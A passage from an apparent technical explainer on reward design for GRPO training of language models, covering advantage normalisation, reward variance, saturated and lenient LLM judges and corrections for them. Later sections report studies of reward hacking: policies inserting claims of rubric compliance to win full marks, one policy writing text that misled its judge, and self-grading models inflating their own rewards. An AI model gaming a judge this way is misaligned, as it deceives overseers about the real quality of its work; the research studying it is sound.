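where $r_i$ is the output's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the change.

### Three groups of eight

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each 1 | Advantage of the other output |
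|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 1s | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Seven 1s and a 0.9 | 0.9875 | 0.033 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven 1s and a 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In the first group every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt, although the developer has paid for eight outputs and eight judgements. The software usually adds a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing zero by zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes code that uses one millionth.

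In the second group, the 0.9 is 0.0875 below the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.033 gives an advantage of −2.65. In the third group, the distances and the standard deviation are both ten times larger, so the advantages are the same. GRPO therefore penalises a trivial flaw in one of eight good answers as heavily as a complete failure.

When a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many outputs received each score. For groups of right and wrong answers, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of each right answer as $\sqrt{n_{\text{wrong}}/n_{\text{right}}}$, which here is $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 0.38. Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the standard deviation, which changes the figures to about +0.35 and −2.47, but the last two groups still have identical advantages.

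The same arithmetic makes some rating faults harmless. The table applies it to the three heat-pump answers of quality 5, 7 and 9.

| Rater | Recorded scores | Muddled | Dense | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5, 7, 9 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Adds 1 | 6, 8, 10 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Compresses, without rounding | 7.25, 7.75, 8.25 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Adds 3, with a maximum of 10 | 8, 10, 10 | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |

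Subtracting the mean reward removes constant leniency, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes an even compression of the scale, but neither step can recover differences lost at a ceiling. Suppose the policy writes a clear answer, a dense one and a muddled one, and the grader gives both the clear and dense answers the maximum score of 10. The dense answer should have an advantage of 0, but training reinforces it as strongly as the clear one. Once the policy stops writing muddled answers, all its outputs score 10, so every advantage is 0 and training on this prompt stops.

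### When the spread is mostly noise

Near a ceiling, the remaining differences between scores are often small, and some of them are random variation in the judge. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) frames the danger as a ratio between true differences in reward and the judge's errors. Suppose the true rewards in a group of $G$ outputs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$, and the judge adds independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_\varepsilon$. An output that is truly one standard deviation above the group's average gets a positive advantage with probability

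$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight outputs, this is 86% if the errors are as large as the true differences. If the true differences shrink to a fifth of the errors, it is 58%, not much better than a coin toss.

These mistakes would do little harm without the division by $s$, because the gaps between rewards are small. The division enlarges those gaps to the same size as the advantages from a group with real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

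Expected scores, the probability-weighted averages of a judge's possible scores, break ties, but GRPO can still magnify small differences between them. If the two outputs in a group have expected scores of 3.99 and 4.01, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would for scores of 1 and 5.

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. The 0.9 in the second group then has an advantage of −0.0875 and the 0 in the third group has −0.875, which preserves the tenfold difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

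The size of a reward difference can matter even when rewards aren't near a ceiling. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model learned to forecast events, with rewards based on the probabilities it gave. Dividing by the standard deviation made those probabilities too extreme and worsened both measures of their quality, but had no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

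Dividing by the standard deviation can also help. If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.50 when $p$ is 50% and 0.22 when $p$ is 95%, so dividing more than doubles the weight of the nearly solved prompt relative to the other. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. The extra weight is useful if the rare failures are real, but harmful if they are mistakes by the judge.

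### The reward-variance theorem

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Reward variance matters as well as accuracy. It measures how much the reward differs between outputs that the current policy is likely to write. When it is low, the training objective is nearly flat, so small changes to the policy hardly alter the expected reward.

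Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by $\gamma$, with all rewards between −1 and 1. Then

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\right)^{1/3}}$$

The last denominator contains the reward variance under the starting policy $\pi_0$, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum output length in tokens, $J$ is the maximum sensitivity of the model's token scores to changes in its parameters, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound shows how slow training must become as the variance shrinks, but it can't predict actual training times because $L^2$ makes it very small for long outputs. It applies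 to true quality as well as to the reward used in training.

The proof starts from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. In the simplest case, each possible output $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and a higher number makes the output more likely. The slope of the expected reward is then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar{r})$$

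where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$. An output affects training only if it is fairly likely and its reward differs from the average. If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, every slope is close to zero.

Razin and colleagues show that when reward variance is low, both the gradient and the higher derivatives are small. The proof needs the higher derivatives to be small because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly enough for the policy to escape the flat region soon.

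The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. A reward model that scores three answers 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 in the right order is perfectly accurate but barely separates them. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues also prove that a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy faster than an accurate one if it scores one very good output far above the rest. It would be a poor choice for long training, however, because it would eventually reward the wrong outputs.

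### Experiments on accuracy and variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label preference data. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. They built a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They then used each of the six to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows three of the five mixtures, with all rewards put on a common scale.

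| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the policy's true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, that advantage could disappear as the policy exploited the reward model's errors.

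After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's outputs at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. The squeezed model has perfect accuracy and low variance by design, which helps make the correlation with accuracy negative.

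A second set of experiments trained several policies of up to 3 billion parameters, using four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best reward model differed between policies. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy but was inaccurate. Training with it increased the reward it assigned more than training with the others increased theirs, but did not produce the best true reward.

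The theory explains why the best choice of reward model depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high reward to only one excellent answer, and the two answers are different. A policy that often writes the first model's answer will learn quickly from that model but will get an almost constant reward from the second.

The rater who adds 3 points to each score, up to a maximum of 10, also provides a less useful training signal as the policy improves. The variance of this rater's scores is 2.7 for answers of quality 3, 5 and 7, 0.9 for answers of quality 5, 7 and 9, and zero for answers of quality 7, 8 and 9. Testing the rater on the first policy's outputs would not have revealed the problem.

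### How far rescaling helps

Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises their variance a hundredfold, but this may not solve the problem because it enlarges the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of outputs, so when the true gradient is nearly zero, most of the estimate may be noise. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the overall pattern.

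GRPO rescales the rewards in each group by dividing by their standard deviation. RLOO, the method used in the main experiments, compares each output's reward with the average of the others but does not do this division. GRPO should therefore work better when the reward is accurate but evenly compressed, because dividing restores the lost spread between rewards. Rescaling would not help if most of the remaining spread were noise, and it cannot separate outputs with exactly the same reward.

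### A judge that gave 95.5% of samples the maximum

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, measured saturation during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write the reasoning for a coding problem. A second model, which did not change, turned the reasoning into a program, and automatic tests checked it. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,T + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where $T$ is the test result and $q$ is a quality score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The uplift $u$ is the second model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, estimated from three attempts each way.

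In the full method, a specially trained reward model supplied $q$. In one comparison, Han and colleagues replaced it with a general-purpose judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept the same rubric. The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%). Its average score was 0.990, so the other 27 samples averaged about 0.78.

| Reward used in training | Average score on four coding benchmarks |
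|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.49 |
| Test results only | 52.28 |
| Tests, uplift and prompted judge | 51.55 |
| Tests and trained reward model, without uplift | 51.55 |
| Tests, uplift and trained reward model | 54.89 |

A judge that always gives a 1 adds no information about quality. If the second model succeeds with probability $p$ when it has the reasoning and $p_0$ when it doesn't, the expected reward becomes $0.5p + 0.5(p-p_0)$, or $p - 0.5p_0$. Since $p_0$ is the same for every sample on a problem, it cancels in GRPO, and the samples are ranked by their chance of passing the tests.

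Saturation can therefore explain why the judge failed to help, but not why the result was 0.73 points below training on tests alone. That gap could be due to chance, or the judge's occasional lower scores may have been misleading. Saturation cannot explain the trained reward model's whole 3.34-point advantage either, because that model had also learned to recognise particular kinds of flawed reasoning. A separate quality score was not enough by itself, since the trained model did no better than the prompted judge when the researchers removed the uplift.

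If the judge's score were the entire reward, and eight samples were independent, all eight would get the maximum with probability

$$0.955^8 \approx 0.69$$

About 69% of groups would then give the policy no training signal. The independence assumption is only illustrative, because the samples in a group answer the same problem. If the judge gives the maximum every time on half the problems and 91% of the time on the others, the overall rate is still 95.5%, but about 74% of groups tie at the maximum. At the extreme, if 95.5% of problems always get the maximum and the rest never do, 95.5% of groups tie at the maximum.

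*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that differences between prompts can only raise the share of tied groups above the figure calculated by assuming independence. In its logged maths training, which used right-or-wrong rewards, 69% of groups of four had tied rewards. In Han and colleagues' experiment, samples with equal judge scores could still differ in their test results or uplift, so the real share of tied rewards was probably much lower than the calculation suggests.

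### More accurate judges and tied groups

Saturation may also explain a surprising result in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The judges were probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. For each probe, the table shows its agreement with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of science answers and the rubric score of a policy trained on its rewards. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

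| Size of the judge's language model | Agreement on fixed answers (F1, maximum 1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The largest probe was the most accurate on the fixed answers but trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave more saturated rewards to the policy's own outputs, leaving less variation within each group. They suggest this may explain the poor result, which would fit the reward-variance theorem, but they did not test it by changing the saturation alone.

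Tied groups don't always cause a measurable loss. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges with rubrics to score groups of eight answers to medical and science questions. The share of groups in which all eight answers tied ranged from 2.6% to 38.8%, depending on the model, the judge and the prompt. The highest figure came from a judge that gave true-or-false verdicts without explaining them. When the same judge wrote an explanation first, only 6.2% of groups tied, yet the policies trained with the two versions had almost the same scores on both medical tests (0.262 and 0.261 on one, 0.323 and 0.321 on the other).

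The tie counts cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, and they include groups that tied at low scores. Losing a third of the groups to ties may do little harm if the rest contain good information. Ties are less harmful than false differences in score, which train the policy in the wrong direction.

### Dropping or replacing tied groups

DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more until it has a full set of mixed groups for each update. If 69% of groups had tied rewards, the developer would need to sample about 3.2 groups for each one kept.

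*MR-IQA-2* (2026) tested resampling while training a model to rate image quality. With ordinary GRPO, every output received the same reward in 15.75% of groups. Resampling cut that to zero and slightly raised the model's average correlations with human ratings, by 0.006 and 0.008. But it required 1.866 times as many sampled outputs and made each pass through the data about 39.5% longer, so the researchers went back to ordinary GRPO.

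Resampling has a further risk when the ties come from a saturated judge. Suppose all eight answers to each prompt are equally good, but the judge wrongly marks down 1% of answers at random. About 7.7% of groups will contain at least one mistake, and resampling keeps only these groups. In most of them, an answer as good as the others gets an advantage of −2.65.

Discarding a tied group also discards its prompt, even if the answers differ in ways the judge's scores cannot capture. *COPO* (2025) argues that tied groups are still useful because they can guide training across all prompts. This is plausible when answers are marked right or wrong, but when a judge scores them, comparing across prompts reintroduces differences in leniency that comparing within a prompt removes.

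Another option is to sample more outputs per prompt. At a 95.5% saturation rate, and assuming independent outputs, all the rewards in a group of 16 would tie 48% of the time, compared with 69% for a group of eight, but the larger group requires twice as many outputs. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, increasing the group size from four to eight raised a maths policy's accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7% under Dr. GRPO. The gain from larger groups should be smaller where ties are already rare.

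The same work also tested advantages based on a fixed standard instead of the group's average, so that a wrong answer is penalized even if every other answer in the group is wrong. This gave 73.8% accuracy with groups of four, without extra samples. A fixed standard is less useful at a ceiling, where it would reinforce all the top-scoring answers equally, regardless of which is best.

### Harder prompts and finer rewards

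Harder prompts can bring scores down from the ceiling. If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. This probability is 8% when $p$ is 99%, 57% when $p$ is 90%, and over 99% when $p$ is 50%. If the prompts are so hard that $p$ falls to 1%, the probability is 8% again, because nearly every group is entirely wrong.

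Developers have to keep writing or finding harder prompts as the policy improves. Judges may also make more mistakes on difficult material. Training on harder prompts also doesn't teach the policy to write the better of two good answers to an ordinary prompt, which is what most users would notice.

Asking the judge for a finer score can reduce ties without changing the prompts. Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10, which reduced ties between pairs of answers in all eight settings they tested. Policies trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. The ratings were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts, and the stronger judge was less accurate with them.

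Judging every criterion in a single call is cheaper, but it increased the number of fully tied groups in all eight settings, in the worst case from 2.6% to 33.8% of groups. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, so leniency as well as ties could help explain why the resulting policies scored higher in only six of 16 comparisons.

Some methods break ties by rewarding an output for differing from the others in its group. This can keep a policy's writing varied, but a different answer isn't necessarily better. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that this method also can't break the tie in a group of two equally good answers, because each is equally far from the other.

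A more direct remedy is to train the reward model on the kind of comparison that GRPO makes. Han and colleagues built their training data from 6,000 maths and coding problems. For each problem, they had a language model make several flawed versions of a good piece of reasoning by inserting small errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing case. A judge scored every version against a rubric. They trained the reward model to predict those scores and to rank the good version above the flawed ones for the same problem, so it couldn't succeed by recognising easy topics.

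On 299 maths problems held out from training, the model gave good versions of the reasoning an average score of 0.93 and flawed versions 0.27, and it ranked the good version higher in 99% of pairs. The held-out errors came from the same process as the training errors, so the test doesn't show how well the model detects mistakes that a policy makes naturally. The test also compares good reasoning with flawed reasoning, which is easier than telling excellent work from good work.

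The method takes a lot of work to set up. The maths half alone required producing and scoring 18,764 flawed versions and training a separate model. The full reward also requires extra runs of the second model to measure uplift. Averaging more of those runs did not always help, as the final score rose from 53.75 with one comparison per sample to 54.89 with three, then fell to 53.18 with five.

Developers can also train a reward model on the current policy's outputs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this doubled the reward variance compared with training on the public dataset. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 66.0% on the policy's outputs but fell from 76.2% to 63.0% on the public dataset's outputs. Developers also have to collect new labels as the policy changes. If the annotators or judges give every good output the maximum score, the new reward model will have the same ceiling.

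## Judges that give credit for wrong or missing content

A judge may give nearly every output full marks because the outputs are good or because it overlooks errors or omissions. The scores look the same in both cases. If the outputs are good, the developer needs a more demanding standard, but that won't help if the judge applying it still overlooks faults.

A pass-or-fail judge has a true positive rate, the share of good outputs it passes, and a true negative rate, the share of bad outputs it rejects. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 14 models. The models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges passed over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, and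 about a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

When bad outputs are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

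If a share $q$ of outputs is good, and the judge has a true positive rate of $t$ and a true negative rate of $n$, the share of outputs that it passes is

$$p = qt + (1-q)(1-n)$$

If a judge passes 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones, a model with a true quality of 60% gets a pass rate of 0.576 + 0.300, or 87.6%. A model with a true quality of 80% gets 91.8%, so a gain of 20 points shows up as about 4. A model that never wrote a good output would still pass 75% of the time, so all pass rates fall between 75% and 96%. Leniency towards bad outputs therefore shrinks the measured differences between models, which a constant shift would not do.

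An older model of leniency separates the two effects. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark quiz answers. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability $P_+$. Most of their judges had a $P_+$ well above 0.5, including GPT-4 Turbo at 0.69 and the largest Llama 2 at 0.99, though a specialised judge called JudgeLM had 0.19. Under these assumptions, $t + n - 1$ equals $P_c$, which is also the fraction of a real gain that appears in the pass rate. The rates of 0.96 and 0.25 correspond to a judge that gets 21% of verdicts right on the merits and passes 95% of the rest. Its low $P_c$ compresses the scores, and its high $P_+$ pushes them towards the top.

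### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who knows both rates can solve the equation for quality:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{p + n - 1}{t + n - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A pass rate of 87.6% becomes a corrected rate of (0.876 − 0.75)/0.21, or 60%.

Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies any error in the pass rate by almost five. With 1,000 outputs and a pass rate near 90%, chance alone moves the pass rate by about 1 point and the corrected figure by about 4.5 points. Errors in the two rates matter more. If the judge really rejects 30% of bad outputs, not 25%, the corrected figure for a model with a true quality of 60% is about 50%. The rejection rate is hard to measure that precisely when bad outputs are rare. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, a sample of 200 human-labeled outputs includes only about 15 bad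 ones, and the estimated rejection rate has a typical error of 11 points.

Jain and colleagues tried combining judges instead. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each method's estimate of the share of valid feedback and the human figure.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Least accurate single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 4.8 |
| Rejection if any 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 |
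| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 |

The rule in the third row, a minority veto, works better than a majority vote because most judges pass nearly everything, so a few objections are more informative than many approvals. The veto still rejected only 30.9% of invalid feedback, while the majority vote rejected 19.2%. The majority vote's error was 14.8 points until the researchers repaired verdicts that their software couldn't read. The veto hardly depended on those repairs.

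The regression estimates the quality of all 14 feedback writers and both rates for all 14 judges at once, by finding the 42 values that best reproduce the 196 observed pass rates. It fails without human labels because good feedback and lenient judges can produce the same pass rates. One labelled set was enough for the regression to match the veto.

The two lowest errors in the table, the veto's 2.8 and the regression's 1.2, are not quite comparable. The 2.8 is the veto's largest error across the six labelled models, which the researchers also used to choose its threshold of four. The 1.2 is the average of six errors, each from calibrating the regression on five models and testing it on the sixth.

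All of these methods estimate an average. The Rogan-Gladen correction and the regression can't identify which outputs are bad, so they can't correct the reward for a particular output. They also assume that a judge's two rates stay the same across models. That may be reasonable for models that never trained on the judge's verdicts, but a policy in training keeps changing its outputs in response to those verdicts.

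### Ordering coffee and judging human rights

A judge with a low rejection rate may still have noticed faults. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, the automated check caught two of nine recurring problems that human reviewers had confirmed. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that the reviewers confirmed.

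Much of this failure happened after the judge had finished. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described faults in confirming orders or tracking the customer's cart. The rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that blocked releases didn't use the rubric and depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests. The notes aren't confirmed defects, so these figures don't measure the judge's own rejection rate.

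The case also shows a limit of the Rogan-Gladen correction. When a check passes everything, $p$ is 1 and the formula gives $n/(t+n-1)$, which is at least 100% whatever the true quality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that never fails anything gives no information about the number of defects.

Other judges err in opposite directions on the same material. For *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), four chatbots answered 1,124 questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, experts labelled the answers, and four models then judged them. Fanar, a Qatari model, caught only 26% of the violations when its prompt named the main principles, and 45% when the prompt included four worked examples. GPT-4o-mini caught 90% of the violations, but its 252 false accusations outnumbered its 112 misses.

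| Judge and task | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs rejected | Visible part of a 20-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, program feedback | 96% | 25% | 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, program feedback | 84% | 54% | 7 points |
| Fanar, human rights | 99% | 26% | 5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, human rights | 89% | 90% | 16 points |

Fanar's figures need some caution because its safety filter blocked about 60% of the violations before it could judge them. The researchers also had the judges classify 711 answers that the experts considered partly in line with human rights. Fanar passed 91% of them, while GPT-4o-mini called 62% violations. Raad and colleagues' leniency score, the share passed minus the share called violations, was about +82 for Fanar and −25 for GPT-4o-mini. Adding examples moved both scores towards zero but did not change the order of the four judges.

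GPT-4o-mini's severity here is weak evidence of how it grades other material. When judging medical answers, the same model was very lenient about missing content.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Judges seem to find missing content harder to spot than wrong content. In a 2024 study, Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong quiz answers by type and had GPT-4 Turbo judge each one against the correct answer. It rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required detail. Newer judges show a related weakness.

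*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer mentions that guidelines vary by region but doesn't ask, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit.

To measure how often judges give credit for missing content, the researchers took 1,000 outputs that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion asked for. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 points more than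 deleting general statements did for the older judge, and by 25 points more for the newer one. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some outputs, but it would have had to do so very often to explain why the judges still gave credit at these rates.

Giving credit for wrong or missing content can reverse the direction of training. Suppose three answers deserve 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The weakest is below the group's average of 0.7, so training should make it less likely. If the judge adds 0.4 for content the answer doesn't contain, its score becomes 0.9 and the average rises to 0.83. Training then makes the weakest answer more likely and the answer that deserves 0.7 less likely.

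Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical conversations with each of these judges supplying the reward. A panel of three stronger judges scored it on other conversations, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the panel's scores fell.

To fix this, they have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the output satisfies it, whether the output contains the required content, and whether there is evidence to support that content. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion.

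If a criterion requires an explanation of why a heat pump works harder in the cold, and an answer includes only the fact that performance varies with climate, the judge might give it 0.8 for satisfaction and 0.9 for support. A content score of 0 reduces the credit to 0. The full method also revises the rubric during training and rewards outputs that a small model can use to answer factual questions.

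On questions about medical abstracts, the full method was 6.0 to 20.4 points more accurate than plain GRPO, the group-relative training method, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points more accurate than the best of three GRPO variants. Removing only the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on a set of hard medical conversations and by 2.6 points on dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

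### Outputs that claim to meet the rubric

In another experiment, outputs increasingly included statements that they were correct. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In the usual method, the small model learned to imitate complete answers from a larger model that had the rubric and instructions to maximise its score. Qwen3-32B then served as the judge during reinforcement learning.

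After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of this model's outputs for statements that the answer was correct or met the rubric. One flagged output, responding to a request for a physics derivation, described a derivation without giving it and scored 1.000. An output from the other model gave formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers had the same judge grade the flagged outputs again, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all outputs fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the fall came from the new instructions, and checking that the quotations were real and substantial lowered the score by only another 0.02. Under the original grading, all eight outputs received full marks in 41.2% of groups. Many of those outputs lacked the required content, so their full marks did not show that the policy had mastered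 the rubric.

In the alternative preparation, called on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own outputs. The larger model, which can read the rubric, supplies its probabilities for each next token, and the small model learns to match them instead of copying whole answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that some answers in the ordinary method contained claims of compliance, which the small model copied and reinforcement learning then rewarded.

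Regrading barely changed this model's average, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence because the researchers regraded only the flagged outputs, and these were too few (1.7%) to move the average far. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to a fixed set of questions with similar instructions. Distillation still scored higher, but only by 0.735 to 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 to 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Distillation's advantage therefore depends a good deal on the judge and on which outputs it grades.

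### When two judges' scores move apart

Scores are most clearly inflated when the training judge's score rises while a better judge's score falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked both scores every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the same outputs on a separate benchmark. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

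Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias can't produce this pattern, because it moves a whole curve up or down without changing its direction. The pass-rate equation supports a stronger conclusion. It can be written as

$$p = (1-n) + (t+n-1)\,q$$

For any judge that does better than chance, $t+n-1$ is positive, so if its rates are fixed, its pass rate rises and falls with true quality. The pass rates of two such judges can't move in opposite directions, so at least one judge's rates must have changed, most likely because the policy had moved towards faults that the training judge misses. The stronger judge's rates could have changed instead, but other evidence points to the training judge. The outputs had turned into repetitive templates, and GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all in one direction. Criteria that it rejected but Claude accepted never made up more than 3.1% of all criteria.

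Rubric dropout tries to slow this process by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ and $w_j$ are the verdict and weight for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All outputs for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. A habit that satisfies only one criterion, such as adding headings to look organised, earns no reward on steps that omit that criterion.

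Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science one. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and each condition was run only once.

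Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check for the same thing and each is dropped independently on half of the steps, both are absent on only a quarter of them. Dropping similar criteria together raises that share to half, and doing so improved Claude's scores further.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better training judge would solve the problem, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, some to score directly and some to reason first, and then used these judges to train policies. When the training judge scored directly, its scores reached or approached the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger direct judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by the reference judge didn't prevent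 it either, nor did a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Tests on fixed outputs did little to predict the results of training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the largest direct judge scored 87.8 and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high scores from the reference judge as well.

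When the researchers read the outputs, they found that those high scores were undeserved. In the 100 outputs they inspected, one policy consistently produced text that misled the reference judge instead of answering ordinary requests. Rewriting the judge's instructions several times didn't fix the problem. The policy, a small model, also won about 90% of its comparisons on a public creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge. The experiment shows that one strong judge is not enough to confirm a high score. It can't show that reasoning judges produce better policies, because it measures success by the reference judge's scores.

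### Models that grade themselves

The incentive to inflate is strongest when a model's own grade is its reward. Africa and Ting (2026) give a short proof in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the model can always award itself a 1, and doing the task properly earns at most $r < 1$ on average. Awarding itself a 1 then earns the model at least $1-r$ more than doing the task each time. If a model's summaries deserve 0.2, it gains 0.8 by grading them 1.

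They tested this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, film reviews and news summaries. In one condition the model's own grade was the reward. In another the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure.

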